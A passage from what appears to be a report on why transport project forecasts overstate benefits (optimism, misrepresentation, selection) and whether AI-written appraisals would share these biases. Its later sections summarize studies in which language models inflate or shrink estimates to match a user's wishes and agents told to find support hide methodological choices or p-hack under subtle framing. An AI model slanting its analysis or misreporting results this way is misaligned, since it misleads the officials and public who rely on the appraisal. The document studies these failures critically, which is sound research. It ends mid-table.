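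Interviewees called this playing the game. One planner said planners often know the real costs but find it difficult to tell councillors and private backers that the budget is too low. A project manager thought decent consultants would reject an obviously bad scheme but had a commercial reason to keep a doubtful one going. The consultants disagreed, saying that their reputation was their main asset and that they worked the same way for a council as for the ministry.

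Most interviewees blamed the problem on routine more than on intent to cheat. One manager first said that people certainly tried to make projects look good, then corrected himself, saying that nobody sat around a table planning how to extract money from the government but everybody knew about the competition. This is a weaker accusation than deception but arguably a more worrying one. A council that costs its tram realistically loses to one that underestimates the cost, so low estimates can become common without anyone telling an outright lie.

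The Department for Transport's 2026 panel described the incentives in milder terms. It complained of "excessive analysis" by sponsors and consultants seeking funding but did not accuse them of falsifying anything. It recommended clearer specifications, and simpler appraisals where these would be enough. Still, a long report can make a weak forecast harder to challenge for a client who cannot judge the work. The panel also found that appraisals give relatively little attention to costs. The consultants in 2004 had said much the same, and explained that their clients asked them to concentrate on benefits.

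In *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval*, Osland and Strand (2010) dispute Flyvbjerg's claim that the most misrepresented projects win approval. He has data only on the winners, and to support the claim he would also need to know how far the losing projects were misrepresented. His interviews show that some people deliberately skew forecasts, but not that this is the main cause of the errors. Osland and Strand add that the theory is hard to refute, because a supporter can treat an admission of misrepresentation as proof and dismiss a denial as a lie.

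They also offer counter-evidence from Norway, where five of eight road projects cost less than estimated and seven brought more benefits than forecast. Norwegian politicians gave BCRs little weight, so there was little to gain from inflating them. The sample is small and includes no railways, where the errors are largest, but it shows that the incentive to misrepresent depends on how a country funds and chooses its projects.

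Næss and colleagues asked the forecasters themselves. Their survey covered 92 Scandinavian experts who build transport models or produce traffic forecasts. These are the shares who agreed, fully or partly:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| It is impossible to predict the future precisely, and this is a main source of error | 53% |
| Forecasts often justify projects that politicians have already decided to build | 48% |
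| Forecasters are under pressure to match the views of clients or superiors | 41% |
| Clients' unrealistic assumptions are a main source of error | 28% |
| Over-optimism about the project is a main source of error | 22% |
| Deliberate manipulation is a main source of error | 14% |

Only 13 people blamed manipulation, but about three times as many reported the kind of pressure that would produce it. Some may not have wanted to accuse their own profession, and others may think that accepting a client's assumptions does not count as manipulation. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the statements about pressure and already-decided projects did not cover whether these cause errors. The low figure for over-optimism is only weak evidence against it as an explanation, because people are bad at noticing their own over-optimism.

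Access Magazine's *No Lying Game*, a comment on Flyvbjerg's 2002 study, describes how optimism and misrepresentation can merge. Its writer thought that talk of lying trivialised a subtler process, in which many of those involved are convinced that the new line is the right answer and subconsciously arrive at cost and revenue figures that support it. They would feel insulted if accused of trickery. Indifference can also bias forecasts. *Explaining suspect behaviour of travel demand forecasters*, based on interviews with 29 forecasters in the United States and Canada, found that those most likely to introduce bias assumed that their analyses had little influence on policy.

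### Selection

Suppose a ministry can fund one of ten projects, each with a true BCR of 1.5. Honest analysts estimate each ratio. Their estimates are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3. The ministry sensibly funds the project with the highest estimate.

Each estimate equals 1.5 + 0.3z, where z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability that all ten draws fall below x is Φ(x)^10, where Φ(x) is the probability that one draw does. The highest draw therefore has a mean of 1.54, and the highest estimate averages 1.5 + 0.3 × 1.54, or about 1.96. The ministry expects a scheme on the edge of the "high" value-for-money band but gets one on the edge of the "low" band. It would avoid disappointment only if none of the ten estimates were too high, which has a probability of one in 1,024.

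The disappointment grows with the number of projects to choose from:

| Projects to choose from | Mean of the highest draw | Average winning estimate | True BCR | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.96 | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name in the study of business decisions. Its basic example has three equally good options and gives the same 0.85 as the table. The effect weakens when the options' true values differ, because the best option then tends to be the one chosen, but it weakens more slowly than the paper first reported. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations for three options spaced one standard deviation apart. When the options are three standard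 deviations apart, the disappointment almost vanishes.

The same thing happens if a ministry considers projects of the same kind one at a time and approves any with an estimate above 1.8. About one in six will pass, and their estimates will average 1.96, as in the contest. If the ministry raises the threshold to 2, about one in 20 will pass, but their estimates will average 2.12, so the disappointment will be greater.

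Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved a general version of this result for transport projects. They assume that forecasts are unbiased across all the candidates and that a better forecast raises a project's chance of approval, though other things can influence the decision too. Then the approved projects' forecasts are too favourable on average, and a higher approval threshold increases the error. They were responding to Flyvbjerg's claim that honest mistakes would scatter around zero, which is true across all candidates but not across the projects that governments build.

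To estimate how large the effect could be, they took 461 road and rail schemes that had competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the recorded costs and benefits as true, added random errors to create forecasts, and selected the 100 schemes with the highest forecast BCRs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, the selected schemes cost about 15% more than forecast, and their forecast benefits were about 15% too high. With a standard deviation of 0.5, both errors rose to about 30%. When only a tenth of the candidates were selected and the standard deviation was 0.4, costs exceeded forecasts by almost 40%. Selection alone could therefore produce errors of the size found in 21 earlier studies, where average overruns ranged from zero to 50%.

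These simulations don't show whether selection caused the real overruns. Eliasson and Fosgerau had no data on how the rejected projects would have turned out, and they say that they refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion. The effect also depends on forecasts having some influence on decisions, and the studies they cite disagree about whether BCRs do. They reply that cost, at least, almost always matters, and that many ideas will have been dropped on rough estimates long before a formal appraisal.

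The errors in the last section fit selection for roads but not fully for rail. If governments select projects mostly on cost, road costs should overrun while road traffic forecasts turn out about right, which is roughly what happened. A Norwegian study that Osland and Strand cite did find that road planners gave more weight to costs than to benefits. But even in the tougher Swedish simulation, forecast benefits were less than 30% too high, a much smaller error than the one in the rail passenger forecasts. Selection probably made the rail errors worse, but something else must have contributed a good deal.

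### Telling the explanations apart

Forecasts for projects that governments rejected could help distinguish these explanations. Optimism and misrepresentation would make those forecasts too favourable as well, while selection would make them slightly too pessimistic, because projects with overly favourable forecasts were more likely to be approved. Nobody can observe the results of unbuilt projects, but an independent team could estimate their costs and benefits again. Some rejected projects are also built years later, and their results can be compared with the original forecasts.

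Researchers would need a large sample to detect the pessimism that selection would cause in estimates for losing projects. In the example with ten projects, the nine losing estimates average 1.45, only 0.05 below the true value. Researchers could detect bias as large as that in the rail forecasts with far fewer cases.

Another test compares the sponsor's forecast with an independent one for the same project. This test has a trap. Suppose an auditor examines only the winning projects from the example. A fresh, unbiased estimate would average 1.5 against the sponsor's 1.96, and the sponsor would look dishonest even though its analysts did nothing wrong. The comparison has to cover every candidate, with independent estimates that analysts make before anyone chooses. The table adds two more tests and shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work:

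| Test | Optimism | Misrepresentation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for rejected projects | too favourable | too favourable | slightly pessimistic |
| Sponsors' forecasts against independent ones, for all candidates | similar, if both start from the project's details | sponsors' more favourable | same on average |
| Sponsors have to pay for overruns | little change | errors shrink | little change |
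| BCRs near the edge of a value-for-money band | no pattern | a cluster just above the edge | no pattern before selection |

By 2004, the British government had recently started to require councils to fund up to a quarter of new light rail schemes, which began to create the conditions for the payment test. Some interviewees expected councils to examine costs more critically if they had to pay part of them. A study of forecasts before and after the change would be better evidence than this prediction.

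Eliasson and Fosgerau propose a test that needs data only from completed projects. If selection contributes to overestimates and forecasting errors add to the true value, the overestimate should be smaller for projects that turn out well. But misrepresentation could produce the same pattern, since a sponsor has the most reason to exaggerate when its scheme is weak.

Næss and colleagues regard the explanations as complementary, which seems right. A sponsor can be sincerely optimistic, ask its consultants for a favourable case, and then win because its estimate also contained an error that happened to favour the project. A single project's overrun cannot show how much each contributed.

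### When an AI system makes the forecast

If optimism is the main cause, the effect of replacing a human forecaster with an AI system depends on how the system produces its figures and what it learned from past appraisals. A system that reasons from the details of the project could repeat the planning fallacy, while one that starts from the record of similar projects might avoid it.

If misrepresentation is the main cause, automation changes much less. The AI system does not need another contract from the council, so one source of pressure may disappear. But the council still wants the tram and competes with other councils for the money. The council also writes the instructions, supplies the cost data and decides which version to submit. Automation could even remove a safeguard, because the planner who knew the budget was too low was at least able to tell an interviewer.

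Selection inflates winning estimates even when forecasters have no motive to inflate them, and it would do so with unbiased AI forecasts as it does with unbiased human ones. More accurate forecasts would reduce the effect. Halving the standard deviation of the errors from 0.3 to 0.15 lowers the average winning estimate from 1.96 to 1.73. Cheap appraisals would increase the effect if they let ministries compare 100 options instead of the ten they compare now.

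That would still benefit the public. Suppose the projects' true BCRs have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the errors in the estimates are as large as before. On average, the project with the highest estimate out of ten has an estimated BCR of 2.15 and a true BCR of 1.83. With 100 projects, those averages rise to 2.56 and 2.03. The ministry gets a better project from the longer list, but the gap between its estimated and true BCR is larger.

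## Whether AI would inherit biased forecasts

A longer list of options helps a ministry find a better tram line. It does not help the ministry judge whether any line is worth building if every forecast on the list is too favourable. A simple argument suggests that AI forecasts would be too favourable:

1. Published appraisals consist mostly of forecasts that analysts made before construction.
2. Language models encounter these forecasts far more often than outturns, both in their training text and in the documents they retrieve for a task.
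3. Language models reproduce the kind of figure they encounter most often.

AI-written appraisals would therefore repeat the planners' optimism.

The claim about published appraisals is well supported. Few people go back to an appraisal once the government has made its decision. Of the 2,062 projects in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, only 327 had a record of both costs and benefits. Published business cases also probably come mostly from projects that won approval, so a model trained on them would learn inflated benefit-cost ratios even if every analyst had been honest. The British government's new practice of publishing business cases for major projects will make forecasts public immediately, but actual costs and benefits only years later, if at all.

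It is harder to establish how often training data includes projects' actual results, because the developers of the leading commercial models do not publish that data in full. Newspapers report the worst overruns at length, and the research on overruns is easy to find. The training data probably contains many optimistic forecasts, fewer accounts of severe overruns, and very little about ordinary projects that finished near their budgets.

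The weakest part of the argument is its claim that models reproduce whatever they encounter most. A language model produces text to suit the request. If a council asks for a business case, the model may give the figures that business cases usually contain. If asked how much rail projects usually overrun, the same model may well give Flyvbjerg's figure of about 40%. Whether a forecast inherits bias also depends a lot on where its numbers come from, which could be the training text, documents the model retrieves, the sponsor's own figures, or a guess that fills a gap.

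### Training text

Experiments on AI models' own work found the opposite of the planning fallacy, which models might be expected to share if they had absorbed human optimism from their training text. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, gave AI agents 222 computer tasks, ranging from exam questions to large software projects, and asked how long each would take. They then had the agents do the tasks with no time limit. The agents used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

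| Model | Forecasts that were too long | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 times |

Earlier in the year, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found an error in the same direction. Across 68 tasks and four model families, models overestimated how long their own work would take by a factor of four to seven, predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds.

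This is weaker evidence against inherited optimism than it looks. Garikaparthi's explanation is that models have learned facts about durations from text but have no experience of their own speed. Most text about how long work takes describes people, who are slower than models at these coding tasks, so models that rely on it overestimate how long they will take. Most text about what a tram line costs describes plans, which tend to underestimate the cost, so a model that relies on it would be too optimistic. Neither experiment included construction, so the extension to tram costs is an inference.

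A preliminary test by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggests that newer models do not simply reuse human durations when estimating how long their own work will take. Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times longer than it would, and Sol estimated about three times longer.

An experiment on public spending suggests that models don't reliably reproduce the published record either, even for some of the best-documented figures in public finance. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. On average, the models gave pensions about 15% of the money, compared with a real share of 40% to 45%, and gave housing about four times its real share.

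The test exaggerates the gap, though. Its twelve areas include education, which is missing from the comparison shares, so the models had less to allocate to the other areas. The prompt also mentioned housing shortages in both countries and asked the models to propose a budget rather than recall one. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were also fairly old. Still, their figures seem to have reflected the problems in the prompt more than the statistics, and a council's brief for a tram will naturally describe congestion and slow buses in detail.

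### Retrieved documents

An AI agent can search for earlier cases while it works. Suppose it looks for tram lines like the council's and finds ten figures for yearly trips, of which eight are forecasts of 34 million and two are actual totals of 20.5 million. If it averages all ten, it gets 31.3 million, about 50% more than the finished lines carried. If it used only the actual totals, it would get 20.5 million. That estimate would be based on only two lines, but it would not be biased towards building.

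Incomplete evidence may also make a model overconfident. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) describes a test with 160 questions, each of which required three linked facts. Confident wrong answers were a bigger problem for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet when it was given one of the facts than when it was given none. The effect disappeared once the model had all three. The less capable Claude Haiku did worst with two facts.

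A business case without the later evaluation of the same line is also partial evidence. The test did not involve forecasts, so it gives little indication of how strong the effect would be in an appraisal. For completed projects, a later evaluation sometimes exists, and adding an instruction to look for it takes almost no effort.

### The sponsor's figures as an anchor

The council's brief will normally contain its own estimates, such as 14 million new trips a year and a cost of £1,000m. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to move towards it, even when the number is arbitrary. Psychologists call this anchoring. To measure it, researchers show a high number in one version of a question and a low number in another, then compare the answers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses this index:

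index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as much as the anchors did. If an analyst puts the tram's cost at £1,150m after seeing £1,250m, and at £900m after seeing £800m, the index is about 0.56.

Jhang asked models for quantities that can be looked up, after showing them anchors that were 1.5 times too high or too low. When the prompt said the anchor came from a random-number generator, the answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an anchoring index of about 0.95. The small shifts are less reassuring for appraisals because models could answer many of these questions from memory, which led Jhang to downgrade the anchoring tests for Sol and two other set-ups.

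Nobody can look up how many people will use an unbuilt tram. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested how anchors affect gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on real facts and on quantities that Bose had invented, which the model could not have known. Its anchoring index was zero on the real facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 on the invented quantities, where its answers were close to the anchor. The figure for people is about 0.49.

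*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence follow it even when they are accurate. A good forecaster should have low confidence about passenger numbers on a new line, so good calibration does not protect against anchoring on the sponsor's figure.

Suppose a model would forecast 7 million new tram trips if it had not seen the council's figure of 14 million. The table shows its forecast if anchoring moves it towards the council's figure by the shares Bose reports.

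| Share of the distance moved | Measured for | New trips a year | BCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | gpt-oss-120B on real facts | 7.0m | 1.30 |
| 0.49 | people | 10.4m | 1.40 |
| 0.95 | gpt-oss-120B on invented quantities | 13.7m | 1.48 |

In the last case, the council would have what looks like an independent forecast confirming its own figure of 1.5, even though the model would have contributed almost nothing.

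Bose's result comes from one model, and *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that the strength of anchoring varied substantially between the six open models it tested. Bose points out that the behaviour may be rational, since the anchor was the only information the model had about an invented quantity. This partly applies to the tram, because the council knows its streets better than any outsider. But a forecaster also has the record of other rail schemes, which carried about a third to a half fewer passengers than their sponsors expected. It is reasonable to start from the council's figure and correct it, but a model with an index near 1 makes almost no correction.

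Prompting does not reliably stop a model from anchoring. Jhang cites a study in which stronger GPT models kept following anchors even when told to ignore them or to reason step by step. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120B's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. It is safer to get the model's forecast before it sees the sponsor's. This is easier for passenger numbers than for costs, because a cost estimate usually starts from the sponsor's own design.

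Anchoring is different from sycophancy, which can affect an appraisal even if the sponsor gives the model no figures at all.

### Gaps that the model fills with a guess

A brief for a tram line may omit the cost of moving pipes under the street, or how quickly buses will slow down in the base case. A human analyst might ring the council for the missing figure. An AI agent can ask too, but it may instead fill in a plausible number and carry on.

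A language model's cost estimates can be far too high or far too low. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared a language model's engineering documents with those of human experts. For a small unmanned ground vehicle, the experts set a unit cost of $0.5m to $0.6m. The model gave a figure higher than the price of an F-35 fighter jet, without any support. It then put the total cost of owning the vehicle at a fraction of its own target purchase price. This was a single case with a model from early 2025 or before, and current models would probably avoid such an obvious contradiction. A more plausible error would be harder to notice, particularly if the model cited an invented source for it.

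Guesses can cause bias even when they do not favour the sponsor. If they are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, they increase the spread of the errors, and the selection effect then makes the winning estimate more optimistic. In the invented contest between ten equally good projects, if guessing raises the standard deviation of the errors from 0.3 to 0.4, the average winning estimate rises from 1.96 to 2.12, while the true BCR stays at 1.5.

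### Language models as travellers

The tram's benefits depend on how many people change their behaviour. Some researchers want to use language models to simulate those people. They give each simulated traveller a description and some memories, offer it a choice of routes or modes, and add up the choices. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior*, warn that errors in modelling behaviour can lead to inaccurate cost-benefit analyses and misguided investment.

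A review of earlier studies finds that AI models can reason about travel in a human-like way, but their preferences and decision rules differ from people's, and they respond less to changes in circumstances. If simulated drivers react too weakly to a tram that saves them ten minutes, too few will switch, and the forecast of new trips will be too low. Simulated travellers could therefore bias appraisals against new lines, whereas the usual bias favours them.

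Liu and colleagues built a system to reduce these differences. One language model makes the simulated travellers' daily choices, and a second compares them with real people's choices and rewrites the travellers' descriptions to bring the two closer. They tested it on data from an experiment in which people chose a route day after day, and it matched both individual choices and total traffic better than earlier methods that used language models. But choosing a route in an experiment is a much narrower decision than giving up a car.

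Ahmadi, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Approach for Active Data Collection, Travel Behavior Modeling*, asked 92 student commuters how they would travel in five kinds of weather, then had nine language models predict the answers. The best model working from text alone was right 69.9% of the time without any fitting to the survey, while a conventional machine-learning model fitted to the survey was right 69.6% of the time. Matching the fitted model without local data is an advantage for a city that cannot afford a large survey.

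However, the students reported what they would do, and nobody checked what they did. The researchers call for larger and more representative samples. Information about how each student usually travelled helped the models most consistently. Such habits help predict trips on the existing network, but they would be less useful for a new tram, which nobody is yet in the habit of using.

A language model can also run a conventional traffic model without imitating anyone. *Large Language Model Assisted Transportation Planning through a Differentiable User Equilibrium Layer* (Lee, Kim and Sohn, 2026) describes a language model connected to an established planning program that calculates a user equilibrium, the pattern of traffic in which no driver can save time by switching routes. The language model translates a request in ordinary English into calculations. One of the paper's two demonstration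 tasks was to adjust the program's travel-time formulas to fit observed traffic counts.

In this system, the traffic figures come from equations that specialists already understand, so the language model has less opportunity to add its own bias. But the calculation starts from a table of how many people want to travel between each pair of places. If the council overestimates those numbers, the traffic figures will also be too high. The system is meant for people without modelling expertise, who are the least likely to notice the error.

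These transport studies are the only evidence in this section that is close to appraisal work, and they test how well models predict choices or fit current traffic. They did not compare a model's forecast for a new line with its later passenger numbers. That comparison is possible for lines that have already opened, but the model's training data may include the results. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research finding that telling a model to forget such information does not have the same effect as leaving it out of the training data.

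### Why an AI forecast might be less biased

A language model can follow an instruction to distrust its documents, whereas the sceptical argument assumes that it only copies them. The overrun research is public, so an analyst can put the average overrun ratios for rail in the prompt. There are several reasons to think this would work.

Models are good at using base rates, the background frequencies that people tend to neglect. Jhang gave models problems in which, for example, 10% of cases have some condition, and a test detects 90% of them but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the rest. A positive result is then correct 50% of the time, though many people would say closer to 90%. Most of the set-ups answered such problems almost perfectly when asked directly. A forecaster needs the same skill to combine a council's estimate with the record of earlier tram projects.

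The advantage was smaller when the numbers were embedded in a story. In a follow-up with only a few problems per condition, the older GPT-4o-mini was off by an average of 11 percentage points and Qwen3-8B by 30. Real evidence on overruns is usually contained in a long document, so an analyst should extract the figures first.

Another argument is that a language model has no career that depends on the tram and does not become attached to a scheme by spending years on it. But the company that sells the model has customers to please.

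Developers can also measure how accurate their systems are. AI systems now make thousands of predictions in public tournaments that score every one, and their results have improved quickly. Næss and colleagues suggested that some transport forecasters, by contrast, never have to compare their estimates with what happened.

The latest comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 AI systems lost by about 12 points. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The choice of system therefore matters, and a council using an ordinary chatbot should not assume that it forecasts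 as well as the best systems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on a different test. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Many systems also ranked above the superforecasters on questions drawn from regular data series, which mostly require looking up figures and establishing base rates. Extrapolating bus passenger numbers is fairly similar work.

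Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the test compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasting, but the Institute lists the same weakness among its caveats. The Metaculus result is stronger on this point because its professionals and AI systems competed in the same season.

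The length of the forecasts is a more serious limit for appraisals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known answers mostly have the shortest horizons. A tram may open several years after its appraisal, and analysts have to forecast another 60 years of use beyond that. Skill over weeks or months is encouraging, but it does not show that a system can foresee a change like the oil shocks that made Danish road forecasts wrong.

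The tournaments also supply better starting figures than a council does. On many ForecastBench questions, entrants see the current price on a prediction market, which combines the views of many people with different interests. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous forum analysis, calculates that 442 of 527 entrants would have scored better by copying that price. No such market exists for the tram's passenger numbers, and a system that copied the figure in its brief would be repeating the sponsor's forecast.

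## Answers that follow the sponsor's wishes

A council can influence an AI-written appraisal without supplying any figures of its own, if the model can tell which answer the council would like. Suppose the council sends an AI agent the same drawings, cost data and traffic counts for the tram three times, each time with a different covering note:

1. Neutral: "Please appraise the tram against the alternatives."
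2. Hopeful: "We are excited about the tram and hope to show that it is good value."
3. Pressing: "We need this approved."

A note about the council's enthusiasm doesn't change how many people will use the tram, so it shouldn't change the benefit-cost ratio. That enthusiasm might be weak evidence that a tram suits the city, but nearly every council that asks for a tram is enthusiastic.

### Sycophancy, obedience and advocacy

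If the ratio is too high with all three notes, something other than the note is the cause, perhaps the agent's sources or its base case. If it is higher with the hopeful note than with the neutral one, the agent has raised it without being asked to. This is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy.

The case is different when the agent is following an instruction. If the council tells it to pick whichever assumptions favour the tram, the council is responsible for the result, and anyone who reads the brief can see why the benefit-cost ratio is high.

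"We need this approved" falls between the two. The request doesn't mention assumptions, but a junior consultant would know what it meant. An agent that responds by raising the forecast is following an unwritten order, and the council can truthfully say that it never asked for the change. British planners described a similar unspoken understanding in 2004.

A reviewer can tell whether an AI was told to favour a project by reading its instructions. With sycophancy, the AI favours the sponsor's stated preference without being told to, and the instructions look innocent, so the reviewer would have to change only that preference and see how the appraisal changes.

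A sponsor is also entitled to argue for its project. Readers know that the strategic case in a business case is the sponsor's argument, so an agent can legitimately help to make that chapter persuasive. But the same document contains the economic case, which is supposed to be an estimate. Describing slow buses vividly in the strategic case is advocacy, but raising the passenger forecast in the economic case to match would be misrepresentation.

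### Why training can reward agreement

Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour partly by asking people which answers are better. They train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly. This works well when people can recognise a good answer, but otherwise they may choose the one they like, and the training then rewards that.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than the humans did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases in which the community had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

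In three further experiments, 2,405 people received either flattering or critical advice about a personal conflict. Those who received flattering advice rated its quality 9% to 15% higher and were about 13% more willing to use the model again. Some described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". A developer who trains on ratings like these, or who counts returning customers, has a reason to make the model more agreeable, much as a consultancy that hopes for another contract has a reason to please the council.

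The study is about quarrels with friends and family, which have no correct answer to calculate, and the researchers did not train a model on the ratings they collected. It therefore supports one step of the explanation, that people reward agreement, but does not show how far the habit extends to data analysis. It plausibly extends to appraisals, because a person rating a long technical answer often cannot check it, like the clients who cannot judge a consultant's work.

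Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but the flattery changed their judgement by about as much in both groups. Labelling a business case as AI-written may therefore do little to protect readers.

### Estimates that move with the wording

The experiment closest to the hopeful tram note used invented data, so the true answer was known. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, made up monthly prices for 50 hospitals, 18 of which merge. In three of the six departments, the merger eventually raises prices by 7% to 10%, and in the other three it has no effect. The true average increase at the end is 4.17%. A sound but simple analysis finds about 2%, because the increases build up slowly and it averages over the whole period after the merger.

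Allen and Peterson gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with one of three requests. In the first, the user asked the model to determine the effect of mergers on prices. In the second, the user said they wanted to show that hospitals raise prices after a merger, and in the third, that they do not. Allen and Peterson ran each combination of model and request 15 or 30 times, then repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 responses.

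The models that performed best with the neutral request tended to inflate their estimates when asked to show an increase and to move them towards zero when asked to show none. The shift towards zero was especially strong in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the newest models tested. Results for the shops were similar.

To compare models, the researchers calculated how much of the neutral estimate disappeared when the user wanted no effect:

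share lost = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) ÷ neutral estimate

If a model finds an increase of 2% with the neutral request and 0.5% under pressure, the share lost is 0.75. The models that were most accurate with the neutral request tended to lose the largest share. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model knows more acceptable ways to analyse the data and is better at guessing what the user wants. Their experiment was not designed to test that explanation, but if it is right, a council that buys the best-performing model could also be buying the one whose estimates shift most towards the result the council wants.

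There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the requests expressed a wish and also told the model to use the data to show the effect, which makes them stronger than the hopeful tram note and closer to an instruction. Second, the researchers recorded a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. If a model calculated an increase of 1.8% but reported no effect because it judged the figure too uncertain, the average would fall as if the model had calculated zero. Some of the movement in the estimates may therefore have come from how the models interpreted their calculations.

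### What agents do when told to find support

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents much more explicit orders. The agents tested three hypotheses on real data: that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI assistance makes programmers slower, and that people who watch more television news have more internally consistent political views. The researchers fixed the quantity each agent had to estimate, and the agents chose everything else, such as which records to exclude and what to control for.

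Each agent worked from one of five briefs. A separate AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each run and rejected runs with serious faults.

| Brief | Instruction to the agent | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Suspect that the hypothesis is false | 21% |
| Neutral | No expectation either way | 23% |
| Hopeful | The hypothesis is true, so expect the data to support it | 22% |
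| Open search | Find the strongest defensible support and describe the exercise honestly | 53% |
| Hidden search | Find support by any means and do not mention the exercise | 57% |

Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. Depending on the dataset, the share of passing runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the hidden-search brief than with the sceptical one.

That headline result mostly measures obedience, because it compares agents told to find support with agents told to doubt. The hopeful brief is a better guide to sycophancy, and its effect seems to have been weaker. In the referee and programming data, the two search briefs produced stronger statistical support than all the others, including the hopeful one. However, the hopeful brief also asked for sound and transparent methods, which a council in a hurry might leave out of its note.

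The agents got their results through ordinary choices. With the television data, sceptical agents usually weighted the survey to match the population, while agents under the hidden-search brief tended to skip this step. With the programming data, the hidden-search agents removed unusually long or short tasks more often. A reviewer could accept either option in each case, so a large gap remained among the other runs even after the auditor rejected more than half of the search runs.

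The auditor was also one of the four models that did the analyses, so it may have missed some of the same problems they did. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand and found no major disagreements. Many of the rejected runs from the two Qwen models failed because of faults such as unfinished reports and misidentified variables, so the rejection rates do not measure manipulation alone.

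The open-search and hidden-search briefs also show the difference between advocacy and misrepresentation. Both called for the most favourable defensible result, but only readers of the open version would know that the figure was the best the sponsor could get. Readers of the hidden version would take it for an ordinary estimate.

An agent that refuses a blunt request may still comply with a subtler one. Asher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, ran coding agents 640 times on data from four published studies with null or near-null results. The agents largely resisted direct pressure to produce a significant result, but a request framed differently could lead them to search for one.

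### Conclusions that move when the estimates do not

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative of these experiments for appraisals. The researchers recorded each agent's estimates separately from its written conclusion. They asked the agents whether immigration reduces public support for policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. The earlier research had found no general effect.

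The study tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Each agent had to write a plan, carry it out, and then choose a verdict: support, lack of support or not testable. Each agent did this 20 times with each of three briefs. Each run produced an average of 53 estimates for Claude Code and 18 for Codex.

One brief told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. This changed some of the agents' methods but had no detectable effect on the results. The average estimate from each agent went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the belief. Verdicts supporting the belief rose from two to five out of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. With so few runs, these differences could easily be chance, though the test could also have missed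 a modest effect. The brief gave the agent the belief as part of its role, which is slightly different from a council saying what it hopes for, so this is only indirect evidence about the hopeful note.

Another brief told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table compares it with the neutral brief:

| Agent | Brief | Estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis | Verdicts of support |
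|---|---|---|---|
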